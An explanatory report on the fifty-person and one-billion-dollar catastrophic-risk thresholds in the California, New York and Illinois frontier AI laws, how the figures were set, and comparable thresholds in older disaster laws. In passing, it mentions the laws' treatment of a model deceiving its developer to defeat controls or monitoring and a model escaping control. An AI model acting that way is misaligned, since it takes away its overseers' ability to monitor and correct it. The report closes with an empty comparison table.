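# Casualty and Dollar Thresholds for Catastrophic Harm in AI Legislation

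## What do the laws say, and what depends on the threshold?

Three American states, California, New York and Illinois, have passed frontier AI laws, which regulate the companies building the most powerful general-purpose AI models. The laws require those companies to publish how they handle certain risks and to report certain accidents to the state. Most of these duties concern a "catastrophic risk", which each law defines partly by a severity threshold, a stated size of harm above which the definition applies. A single incident meets the threshold by exceeding either the casualty figure, fifty people killed or seriously injured, or the damage figure, one billion dollars of property damage.

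California legislated first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) define catastrophic risk in almost the same words as California's law, so a description of California's definition covers all three.

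### Which companies the laws cover

The laws apply to developers of frontier models. A frontier model is a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. Foundation models are trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. Later rounds of training count towards the total, so a developer can push a model past the threshold after the original run, as the law firm Cooley stresses in *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

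Anyone who has trained such a model, or has started to, is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers have the heavier duties, so a start-up with an enormous model but modest sales does not have them.

### The elements of the definition

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of harm, so a model can pose one without having caused any harm. The act defines neither "foreseeable" nor "material". In ordinary legal usage, a foreseeable risk is one that a careful developer could anticipate, and a material risk is one large enough to matter to a decision. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the full definition in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

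The risk must be that the developer's own activity will "materially contribute" to the harm, which is a looser test than being its sole cause. If a model coaches a terrorist who then releases a pathogen, the terrorist bears the main blame for the deaths, but the developer may still have contributed materially. The definition covers developing, storing, using and deploying a model, so it applies to much more than sale to the public. For example, it includes a company's use of a model by its own engineers and its storage of an unreleased model that thieves could copy.

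The harm must then exceed one of the two figures. Fifty-one serious injuries without any property damage would qualify, but fifty would not. A loss of 1.1 billion dollars would qualify even if nobody was hurt. Property includes intangible property, but the act excludes any loss in the value of equity, so a collapse in a company's share price does not count. Lawyers can still dispute how to count people and dollars near the thresholds.

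All of this harm has to arise from one incident. A thousand separate frauds of two million dollars each add up to two billion dollars, but they do not meet the damage threshold unless someone can show that they form a single incident.

The incident must also involve the model in one of three kinds of listed conduct:

- expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
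- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, where no human exercised meaningful oversight;
- escape from the control of the developer or the user.

The definition excludes harm from any other behaviour, no matter how large the harm is, and people can still dispute exactly what phrases such as "meaningful human oversight" cover.

The definition also excludes risks from information that people can already find, in substantially similar form, somewhere other than in a foundation model. It excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a frontier model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

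Suppose a developer is about to release a frontier model that can guide an amateur through making a nerve agent, and its testers conclude that somebody may well use it to kill two hundred people at a train station. This meets every element of catastrophic risk. If a website already offers much the same instructions, the exclusion for public information applies and there is no catastrophic risk. There is also none if the worst plausible attack would poison thirty people, because the harm falls below the casualty threshold. If the model instead teaches bomb-making with conventional explosives, the risk doesn't qualify even with the same target and death toll, because that help is not on the list of covered assistance.

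### Severity without probability

SB 53's thresholds of fifty people and one billion dollars measure the severity of a harm but not its likelihood, and the law sets no minimum probability. Suppose two models could each help a plot to kill a thousand people, and the chance of this happening is one in twenty with the first and one in ten million with the second. The possible deaths exceed the casualty threshold equally in both cases. Only the word "material" can distinguish the two risks, and the legislature did not say how likely a harm must be for its risk to count as material.

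Developers fill that gap themselves. A large frontier developer must describe the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and it may set several tiers. The legislature fixed the severity threshold, but each company writes its own capability thresholds and can revise them. A regulator who thinks a company has tolerated too high a chance of disaster has no statutory number to hold it to.

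### The duties that rest on the definition

The largest duty under SB 53 is for large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework. SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks, so the severity threshold determines which harms the framework must address. Companies may also include lesser harms. The framework must cover ten topics, including the company's capability thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of its unreleased models and the risks of using models internally. Developers must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within thirty days.

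Only part of a transparency report depends on the definition of catastrophic risk. Every frontier developer must publish a report when it deploys a new model, with information such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, regardless of the size of any harm. Large frontier developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

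Some of the riskiest use of a model may happen before its public release. California therefore requires large frontier developers to send its Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer specifies. In New York, a developer needs the regulator's agreement to use a different schedule. These summaries stay confidential.

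The ban on misleading statements is closely tied to the definition of catastrophic risk. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, and large frontier developers must also be truthful about their compliance with their frameworks. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. A false claim about a smaller danger would break this rule only if it also misdescribed the framework, though it might still violate consumer-protection or securities law. In the comments under *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, a forum post that summarises the act, one reader objected that the ban gives companies a reason to stay silent about catastrophic risk. Another replied that the duty to publish frameworks and assessments prevents complete silence. That is a good reply for official documents,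 but companies can still choose to say nothing in interviews and blog posts.

SB 53 protects whistleblowers whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, the accidents that developers must report. A developer may not retaliate against such an employee for reporting, with reasonable cause, either a "specific and substantial danger" to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk or a violation of the act. Only the first kind of report depends on the severity threshold. The whistleblower provisions are in the Labor Code, which defines catastrophic risk with the same figures but refers to a "foundation model" instead of a "frontier model". They therefore also protect an employee of a frontier developer who reports a danger from one of its smaller models.

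SB 53 penalizes breaches of these duties, not the harm itself. A large frontier developer that fails to publish or report, makes a forbidden statement or violates its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to one million dollars per violation, which only the Attorney General can sue to recover. If its model contributes to sixty deaths but the company has met every duty, it owes nothing under SB 53, although it may be liable under other law. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty section applies only to large ones.

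### Four kinds of critical safety incident

SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents, a term that covers four kinds of event. Two of them do not depend on the severity threshold, and injury to one person is enough to make them reportable. A developer must report if someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers, adjusted in training, that determine its outputs), or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results. It must also report any loss of control of a frontier model that results in death or bodily injury.

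Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about is a third kind of incident, and it does depend on the threshold. Deception also depends on it, but less directly. A developer must report a model that deceives the developer to defeat its controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Harm above the threshold must have become more likely, but no one has to be hurt, and again no number is set for the probability.

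Suppose a user follows a model's expert instructions and releases a toxin that kills thirty people. Nobody stole the weights, and the model neither escaped control nor deceived its developer. On the plainest reading of SB 53, the developer would not have to report this, because thirty deaths fall below the casualty threshold. If the model had escaped control and one person had then died, the developer would have to report it. The Labor Code version also counts theft of weights that leads only to property damage.

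### From a ban on release to a duty to disclose

Earlier texts used a severity threshold more harshly, to ban the release of some models. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act defined a "critical harm" rather than a risk of harm. SB 1047, as reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), barred a developer from making a model available, or using it for much beyond training and testing, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes the bill in the same terms. Cooley reports a similar ban in the original RAISE Act, with a casualty figure of one hundred or more people. The enacted laws use different figures and attach a different consequence to meeting them.

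SB 1047's probability test was the word "unreasonable", which in negligence law can lead a court to weigh a danger against the burden of avoiding it. A wrong judgment could have kept a product off the market. Under SB 53, a developer that finds a catastrophic risk must describe the risk and how it responded, and may then release the model. The Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* calls the act the "weaker sequel" to SB 1047, which is a fair description on this point. The center, a nonprofit research group, traces the change to a working group that Newsom convened after his veto, which recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

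SB 53 can still restrict release indirectly. A large frontier developer must comply with its own framework, so a company that promises there not to deploy a model above a certain capability level would violate the law by doing so, though the company chooses whether to make that promise. New York and Illinois also forbid large frontier developers to operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. The statement covers ownership and contact details, and the requirement applies however safe the model is.

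### When the laws take effect

As of October 2026, only California's law is in force. New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the codified text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). Amendments moved that date from the ninetieth day after the act became law. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Illinois act on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

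| | California (SB 53) | New York (amended RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 29, 2025 | March 27, 2026 | July 6, 2026 |
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest civil penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
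| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |

All three laws shorten the reporting time to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Illinois alone requires a yearly independent audit, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois act delays the framework and the audit to 2028 but sets no later date for transparency reports. During 2027, a large frontier developer must therefore summarise risk assessments "conducted pursuant to" a framework that Illinois does not yet require. Companies that already publish a framework for California can use that one.

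## How did the figures become fifty people and one billion dollars?

New York and Illinois took their severity thresholds from California, which developed them over eighteen months in two bills, the first of which was vetoed. The drafters started in March 2024 with "mass casualties", which had no number attached, and 500 million dollars of damage. By September 2025 they had settled on more than fifty people and more than one billion dollars. Committee papers show fairly closely when the figures changed but give almost no reasons. Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote both bills. The closest thing to an explanation is his communications director Erik Mebust's remark to the San Francisco Public Press that "we had to pick a number".

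Each time the California Legislature amends a bill, it publishes a new version, called a print. The table lists the figures in the main versions of the California bills and in the laws that followed.

| Date | Text | Term | People | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 20, 2024 | SB 1047, early print | Hazardous capability | "Mass casualties", for weapons only | At least $500 million, for cyberattacks and autonomous crimes only |
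| June 2024 | SB 1047, Assembly committee version | Critical harm | "Mass casualties" | At least $500 million, except for weapons |
| August 2024 | SB 1047 as passed, then vetoed | Critical harm | "Mass casualties" | At least $500 million, except for weapons |
| July 8, 2025 | SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | More than 100 | More than $1 billion |
| September 2, 2025 | SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 | $1 billion |
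| September 5, 2025 | SB 53, final text | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 | More than $1 billion |
| December 2025 | Original RAISE Act | Critical harm | 100 or more | At least $1 billion |
| March 27, 2026 | Amended RAISE Act | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 | More than $1 billion |
| July 6, 2026 | Illinois SB 315 | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 | More than $1 billion |

### SB 1047 and "mass casualties"

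The first version of SB 1047 relied on the idea of a "hazardous capability". A model had one if somebody could use it to cause certain harms that would be significantly harder to cause without it. The Senate Judiciary Committee, in *SB 1047* (2024), listed the harms:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon with mass casualties;
- at least 500 million dollars of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
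- at least 500 million dollars of damage by a model acting autonomously in a way that would be criminal for a human;
- other threats of comparable severity.

The bill measured harm from weapons in casualties and harm from cyberattacks and autonomous crimes in dollars. A cyberattack that shut down hospitals and killed two hundred patients but caused little financial damage would have come under the bill only through the clause on comparable threats.

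Before training a model, a developer had to decide whether it could reasonably rule out a hazardous capability, with a margin for safety and for later modification by others. If it couldn't, it had to secure the model against misuse, be able to shut it down and follow a written safety protocol. The 500 million dollar figure therefore helped determine which companies needed safeguards before training. The committee's description of the bill includes the figure without a source or reason.

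Three advocacy groups sponsored SB 1047: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. In California, a bill's sponsor is an outside organisation that promotes it and often helps draft it, while the legislator who carries it is its author. The committee reported support from technology companies and labor organisations. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, and a coalition of industry associations opposed the bill.

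By June 2024 Wiener had replaced "hazardous capability" with "critical harm". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *SB 1047* (2024), described a version of the bill in which cyberattacks and autonomous crimes counted if they caused either mass casualties or 500 million dollars in damage, so the hospital attack would now have qualified. The cyberattack clause also counted several related incidents together. The weapons clause still required mass casualties. A radiological device that contaminated a port and caused two billion dollars in damage, but hurt nobody, would have counted only if it qualified as a harm of comparable severity. Under SB 53 the same device would meet the damage threshold directly.

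The committee's amendments that month put a new board above the proposed regulator, allowed the regulator to update the definition of a covered model from 2027, and required outside audits from 2028. They left the 500 million dollar figure unchanged. The California Chamber of Commerce, the trade group TechNet and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill. Committee staff replied that it would prohibit use only in "extreme cases" of mass casualties or massive economic damage.

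Wiener amended the bill again in August, after talks with industry, academics and open-source developers. Nathan Calvin, then senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, listed the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The amendments removed the proposed regulator, limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent risk, and replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" with a duty of "reasonable care". His list includes no change to the figures. The text that passed, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), kept the figure of 500 million dollars and adjusted it yearly for inflation, which the later laws do not do.

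The passed bill defines more than a dozen terms, but not "mass casualties". Emergency services often use the phrase for any event that overwhelms local hospitals, which might mean a dozen victims in a rural county and several hundred in Los Angeles. A developer worried about a plot to kill forty people could not have told from the bill whether it had to withhold its model. A number removes that doubt, which may be why SB 53 has one, but that is a guess from comparing the two bills.

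### One hundred people in July 2025

The Assembly committee later quoted a passage from Newsom's September 2024 veto message in which he complained that SB 1047 lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He does not mention casualties or damage in that passage.

For the first half of 2025, SB 53 dealt only with whistleblowers and CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster. Wiener added the duties to publish and report in early July, after Newsom's working group had finished its report. The committee's staff analysis ran to 53 pages, and at the hearing on July 16, Assembly member Jacqui Irwin objected that the committee had had only about a week to digest the new material (CalMatters transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2025).

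The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), gives the definition of catastrophic risk in the July 8 version of the bill. The term covered a risk of death or serious injury to more than 100 people, or of more than one billion dollars in "damage to rights in money or property". The harm had to arise from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" involving a dangerous capability. Unlike SB 1047, the bill specified a number of people and applied the same two thresholds to every kind of listed conduct. Its damage threshold was twice that of SB 1047.

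Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action sponsored both SB 1047 and SB 53, and the Secure AI Project replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund as a sponsor for SB 53. Supporters of SB 53 included Common Sense Media, the California Labor Federation and the University of California. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet opposed it unless it was amended.

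The sponsors did not point to the working group's report as the origin of the figures, although Wiener presented SB 53 as carrying out the group's recommendations. In a letter that staff excerpted in the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), the Secure AI Project and its allies matched the safety protocols, transparency reports, incident reporting and whistleblower protections to particular passages of the report, but they did not match either figure to anything in it.

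### Finding the print in which 100 became 50

The lower casualty figure appeared at least one print before the amendments of September 5, 2025, to which the Public Press dated it. In the analysis that contains the sponsors' letter, staff described the September 2 print as covering risks of "more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage". The July committee analysis has the same sentence with the number 100, so somebody updated it deliberately.

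Both analyses use "deaths" where the bill has "death of, or serious injury to", which makes the threshold sound much higher than it is. An attack that killed five people and seriously injured sixty would exceed the casualty figure in the final law, but someone who read only the summary would think it fell far short.

PolicyRisk's *California SB 53* dates the Assembly's four prints to July 8, July 17, September 2 and September 5. The casualty threshold was more than 100 people in the July 8 print and more than 50 by September 2, so it changed in either the July 17 or the September 2 print, more likely the latter. The July committee analysis summarises the amendments that became the July 17 print, and it includes no new casualty figure, although it covers details such as a minimum revenue of $100 million for large developers and reporting of imminent threats within 24 hours. By September 2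 the minimum revenue had also risen to $500 million. The September 2 print followed the Assembly Appropriations Committee's decision on August 29 to release the bill with amendments. That committee deliberates in secret on the bills it holds back for this kind of review, which may help to explain why the reason for the lower casualty threshold is hard to find.

### Was the lower figure a concession?

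For the hearing on September 11, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection published a new analysis listing thirteen changes that had narrowed SB 53 "to address opposition concerns". They include the loss of independent audits, the higher revenue threshold, a cut in the maximum penalty from ten million dollars to one million, and the removal of contractors from whistleblower protection. The list omits the reduction of the casualty figure from 100 to 50. The date of that change cannot explain the omission, because the list includes the higher revenue threshold, which dates from July. A better explanation is that every item on the list narrows the law, while the lower casualty figure broadens it. For example, the final definition covers a planned poisoning of seventy people, which the July definition did not.

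The second floor analysis, in the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), covers the September 5 print. Staff reused the same list under the neutral heading "Recent amendments" and again left out the change to the number of people, though a change that widened the bill would have fitted there. Wiener also left it out when he described the amendments to the committee on September 11, and nobody else at the hearing mentioned it, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). He and Adam Billen of Encode told members that the late changes came out of negotiations with the governor's administration and other stakeholders.

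Other changes to the same definition favoured the industry. The final text drops "scheme, or course of conduct" and keeps only "single incident". If a model drained 1.5 billion dollars from thousands of companies over a year, the July text would have covered the thefts as one scheme, but the final text may exclude them. The final text also replaces "damage to rights in money or property" with "damage to, or loss of, property", and it excludes lost equity value. The July text covered a model that helped with a cyberattack, while the final text requires the model to engage in the attack itself, without meaningful human oversight. The final definition is wider than July's for a single attack that hurts between 51 and 100 people, and narrower in most other respects.

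The industry's written objections do not suggest that it sought the lower number either. At the July hearing Ronak Daylami of the California Chamber of Commerce asked for simpler and narrower definitions, and a lower casualty figure would broaden the definition. In September her organisation, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association still objected to the focus on company size, the handling of trade secrets, the whistleblower rules and the penalties. The Chamber of Progress called the definition of catastrophic risk "vague and overreaching", but its complaints were about the words "materially likely" and the idea of a model evading control. It also criticised an "arbitrary" threshold of 100 million dollars in computing costs, which the July draft did not have, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*.

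One legislator thought 100 was too high. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the privacy committee, told Wiener at a hearing that they were both Jewish and believed every life to be sacred, and that a hundred "seems like a lot". She suggested that they keep discussing it. The Public Press reported the exchange without dating the hearing, and it does not appear in CalMatters' transcripts of the SB 53 discussions on July 16 and September 11. It probably took place on July 15, when the Judiciary Committee also discussed the bill. Bauer-Kahan joked the next morning that she had been with most of the room less than twelve hours earlier.

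If that date is right, the number fell within seven weeks of her remark. She led a committee whose cooperation Wiener needed, and lowering the figure did him little harm with the industry while other amendments were giving it much of what it wanted. Her objection could plausibly have produced the change, though this is conjecture because no document connects the two events. If it did so at once, the lower figure would appear in the July 17 print.

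### What Wiener's office said

The Public Press interviewed Wiener on September 17, after the bill had passed and before Newsom signed it. Wiener said he could not recall many of the details after the rush at the end of the session. The newspaper then asked his staff why the bill was amended and who had edited individual lines. A spokesperson replied by email that they were "unable to answer these questions". Mebust did say that the discussions included the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Anthropic, an AI company that publicly supported the bill, gave technical assistance, and Wiener held talks with TechNet.

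When Mebust spoke of picking a number, he said officials had to make AI companies understand the consequences of large-scale safety events. That is a reason to set a visible threshold, but it would support 40 or 200 people as well as it supports fifty. Many legal thresholds, such as speed limits and the voting age, are conventional in this way and can still be effective. But the choice of fifty was also conventional, so nobody should read it as the result of a calculation about AI.

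Wiener came closest to discussing scale in public on September 11, when Assembly member Diane Dixon asked him for the worst scenario he had in mind. He named models that help make weapons of mass destruction, models that make it easier to shut down the banking system or the electric grid, and cybercrimes that affect huge numbers of people. He added that a chatbot that encourages a child to commit suicide is catastrophic for the family but "may or may not fall into the definitions in this bill". One death is far below the casualty figure, while his other examples would far exceed fifty casualties or a billion dollars if they happened in full, so they don't help in choosing between 50 and 100.

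The Public Press criticised the result on different grounds. It divided the maximum penalty of one million dollars by fifty to get 20,000 dollars per life. But the penalty is for breaking the act's duties, regardless of how many people die.

### Why one billion dollars?

The doubling of the damage figure is even less well explained than the halving of the casualty figure. Wiener and his witnesses did not discuss it at either hearing, and the Public Press did not report a reason. Inflation cannot account for it, since prices rose only a few percent between the two bills.

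Wiener had a good motive for raising the figure, since a larger one makes a law narrower and he was trying to win over a governor who had vetoed his previous bill. He said at the July hearing that, given the veto, he needed to be sure the administration would support the new bill, but he did not connect this to the figure. Another possible explanation is that New York and California drew on common drafting. The New York Legislature had passed the RAISE Act by the time of that hearing, as Bauer-Kahan pointed out, and the act's figures of 100 or more people and at least one billion dollars are almost identical to those in the July print of SB 53. The similarity does not show which state's drafters borrowed from the other, if either did.

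The figures also do not seem to come from a common valuation of life and property. The July print paired one billion dollars with 100 people, or ten million dollars for each person killed or seriously injured. By September the casualty figure had fallen to 50 while the damage figure stayed the same, which doubled the implied rate to twenty million dollars. If the drafters had derived one figure from the other, they would have had to change both.

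### New York and Illinois

New York reached fifty by adopting California's definition in the amendments of March 2026. The RAISE Act, which Andrew Gounardes carried in the State Senate, still set the casualty figure at 100 or more when Hochul first signed it. The same amendments dropped the law's ban on release and cut its highest fine for repeat offences, which the Public Press had put at 30 million dollars in September 2025, to three million. Here too the casualty figure became stricter while the rest of the law became milder. The borrowing is enough to explain the number, because a state that adopts another's definition to keep rules uniform has no reason to reopen it.

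Illinois then adopted the same definition in SB 315 without changing either figure, though it departed from California by restoring the independent audits that Wiener had given up in negotiations over SB 53. A separate Illinois bill on developers' liability, SB 3444, also defines severe harm by numbers of people and dollars.

California's legislature passed SB 53 by 59 votes to 7 in the Assembly and 29 to 8 in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. This review does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk, which contains the figures of fifty people and one billion dollars. The act gives no agency the power to change those figures, so changing them would require new legislation. The Secure AI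 Project had quoted the working group's advice that policymakers should be able to adapt thresholds over time, but the act applies that advice only to the size of models and companies.

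## Which earlier laws define a disaster by deaths or dollars?

Legislators attached legal consequences to death counts and dollar amounts long before the first frontier AI bill. Some of these laws use thresholds to determine who pays for a disaster, and others to determine who must report or investigate one. Most of the thresholds are far below fifty people and one billion dollars, and nearly all apply to an event that has already happened.

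### Figures that settle who pays

Insurers largely stopped covering terrorism after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 (TRIA), which requires commercial insurers to offer the cover and commits the federal government to sharing their losses after a large attack. The current text, in the US Treasury's *TRIA Consolidated Statute*, sets two dollar thresholds. The Treasury Secretary can certify an event as an act of terrorism only if it causes more than five million dollars of property and casualty insurance losses. The government then pays only if insured losses from all certified acts in a calendar year exceed 200 million dollars.

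Past that point, each insurer bears a deductible equal to 20 percent of its relevant premiums from the previous year, and the government pays 80 percent of the rest. An insurer with one billion dollars of premiums and 700 million dollars of losses would bear the first 200 million and a fifth of the remaining 500 million, and the Treasury would pay the other 400 million. The government pays nothing toward insured losses above 100 billion dollars in a year. If the industry's losses stay below a certain amount, which was 42.7 billion dollars in 2022, the Treasury must use surcharges on insurance policies to recover 140 percent of what it paid, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Terrorism Risk Insurance*.

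TRIA measures what commercial insurers owe, excluding health and life insurance, so a death adds to the total mainly through workers' compensation or a liability claim. The Treasury did not certify the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, which killed three people and injured more than 260. *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop* (Hemenway, 2026) reports that no certified event has ever triggered the program. The act affects business even without an attack, because insurers must offer terrorism cover.

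Two certified attacks that each cost insurers 120 million dollars in the same year would together pass the payment trigger, but the single-incident rule in the AI laws would count them separately. Only the Treasury Secretary can certify an attack. The Secretary must consult the Secretary of Homeland Security and the Attorney General but cannot delegate the decision, and no court can review it. The damage must occur in the United States, with exceptions for American aircraft, ships and diplomatic premises.

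The program ends on December 31, 2027, unless Congress extends it. In June 2026 the House voted 373 to 15 for a bill that would raise the certification figure from $5 million to $10 million starting in 2029, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *House advances ABA-backed bill to reauthorize Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026). The Senate passed a different bill on September 28, and Hemenway notes that the two chambers still had to agree on one text.

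Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which governs compensation for nuclear accidents in the United States, numerical thresholds determine how hard it is for victims to sue. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can declare an accident an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence" if a substantial amount of radioactive material or radiation leaves the site and causes, or probably will cause, substantial damage to people or property off-site. Regulations set numerical thresholds for both the release and the damage. The eCFR, the government's online edition of federal rules, lists them under *Extraordinary Nuclear Occurrences*.

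A release counts as substantial if, for example, somebody outside the site could have received a whole-body dose above 20 rems, four times the usual yearly limit for a nuclear worker. It also counts if it contaminates at least 100 square metres of neighbouring property above stated levels. The damage is substantial if any one of these is true:

- five or more people outside the site die or go to hospital within 30 days, with clinical evidence of injury from the material;
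- one person suffers at least 2.5 million dollars of damage, or everybody together suffers at least five million;
- at least 50 people each suffer 5,000 dollars or more of damage, and the total is at least one million.

Damage includes the cost of making property usable again and financial losses from protective measures such as evacuation. The dollar figures date from 1968.

Anyone affected can ask the NRC for a determination. If the commission publishes a request for information and then reaches no decision within 90 days, the event does not qualify unless the commission extends the time. A positive determination awards no money. Victims must still sue and, if the company disputes them, prove their injury, its cause and its cost. But the NRC explains that companies covered by the act give up certain defences, such as arguing that they were not at fault. The commission decided that the 1979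 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania was not an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, so the companies there kept their defences.

The regulation includes a warning that its radiation levels are for administrative purposes only and do not mark the point at which exposure starts to injure people. The California Legislature attached no such warning to the figure of fifty, though Mebust's remark about picking a number comes close to one.

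Federal disaster aid depends partly on a dollar figure that rises with a state's population. After a flood or a storm, the governor asks for help, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) assesses the damage, and the President decides whether to declare a major disaster. For repairs to roads, schools and other public facilities, FEMA compares the estimated cost of assistance with an amount per resident. That amount was $1 in 1986, and FEMA has adjusted it for inflation every year since 1999, to $1.89 in fiscal year 2025. At that rate, the total is about $75 million for California and $1.1 million for Wyoming. For aid to households, FEMA considers how many people are dead, injured or missing, but its rules set no minimum number.

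These indicators guide the President but do not bind him. FEMA also considers insurance, other recent disasters and how concentrated the damage is, so a badly hit county can qualify even if its state falls short overall. Congress has barred the government from denying assistance to an area solely because of an arithmetic formula based on income or population. The AI laws have no such flexibility, so an attack that seriously injures forty people in a town of two hundred falls below the casualty threshold in all three states.

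### Figures that settle who reports or investigates

The European Union's Seveso III Directive takes its popular name from an Italian town that a chemical plant contaminated with dioxin in 1976. It covers sites that hold large quantities of dangerous substances. The European Union's *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012) defines a "major accident" in words, as an occurrence such as a major emission, fire or explosion that leads to serious danger to health or the environment. Numbers come in afterwards, when a national government has to decide whether to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive body. They are in Annex VI, *Criteria for the notification of a major accident to the Commission*, and any one of them is enough:

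- one death;
- six people on the site, or one person outside it, in hospital for at least 24 hours;
- a home outside the site that the accident makes unusable;
- an evacuation or confinement of more than two hours that adds up to at least 500 person-hours;
- a loss of drinking water, electricity, gas or telephone service for more than two hours that adds up to at least 1,000 person-hours;
- property damage of at least two million euros on the site or 500,000 euros outside it;
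- environmental damage of a stated extent, such as long-term damage to half a hectare of protected habitat or ten kilometres of river;
- effects in another country.

Person-hours are the number of people affected multiplied by the hours the disruption lasts. If police keep 200 people indoors for three hours after a leak, the total is 600 person-hours, and the government must notify the Commission even if the leak hurts nobody. A leak involving at least 5 percent of the quantity that puts a site in the directive's stricter tier also requires notification, whatever its effects.

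Governments have up to a year to report an accident, and the information goes into a shared database so that other countries can learn from it. The European Union also asks them to report accidents and near misses that fall below the thresholds if they are of particular technical interest for prevention.

China sorts workplace accidents into four grades under the State Council's *Regulations on the Reporting, Investigation and Handling of Work Safety Accidents* (2007). An accident reaches a grade if it meets the threshold for any one of three measures.

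| Grade | Deaths | Serious injuries | Direct economic loss | Who investigates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Fewer than 3 | Fewer than 10 | Under 10 million yuan | County government |
| Relatively serious | 3 to 9 | 10 to 49 | 10 million to under 50 million yuan | City government |
| Serious | 10 to 29 | 50 to 99 | 50 million to under 100 million yuan | Provincial government |
| Extraordinarily serious | 30 or more | 100 or more | 100 million yuan or more | State Council, or a department it authorises |

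One hundred million yuan is about 14 million dollars. The head of the company must report an accident to the local authorities within an hour. The accident's grade determines which level of government investigates and how much the responsible company is fined. The highest fine under the 2007 regulation was five million yuan. The revised Work Safety Law of 2021 set a range of 10 to 20 million yuan for the top grade, with larger fines in the gravest cases.

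Officials can raise an accident's grade if victims die within 30 days, or within seven days for road accidents and fires. If a late death raises the grade, the higher level of government may start its own investigation. China now also grades cybersecurity incidents on a four-step scale.

### A catastrophe defined in words

The Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act of 2006 defines a "catastrophic incident" without numerical thresholds. The term covers any natural disaster, act of terrorism or other man-made disaster that results in "extraordinary levels of casualties or damage or disruption" severely affecting an area. These effects can be on the population, including mass evacuations, or on infrastructure, the environment, the economy, national morale or government functions.

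The vagueness does little harm there, because FEMA mainly uses the definition to plan for the kind of event the country's emergency system must be able to handle. Planners can work with a word like "extraordinary", but a company that faces a penalty for failing to report an incident has more need to know which incidents count. SB 1047 used "mass casualties" without a number for a much more consequential purpose, deciding whether a company could release a model at all.

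### How the AI laws compare

| Law | What counts | Figure | Time and place | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
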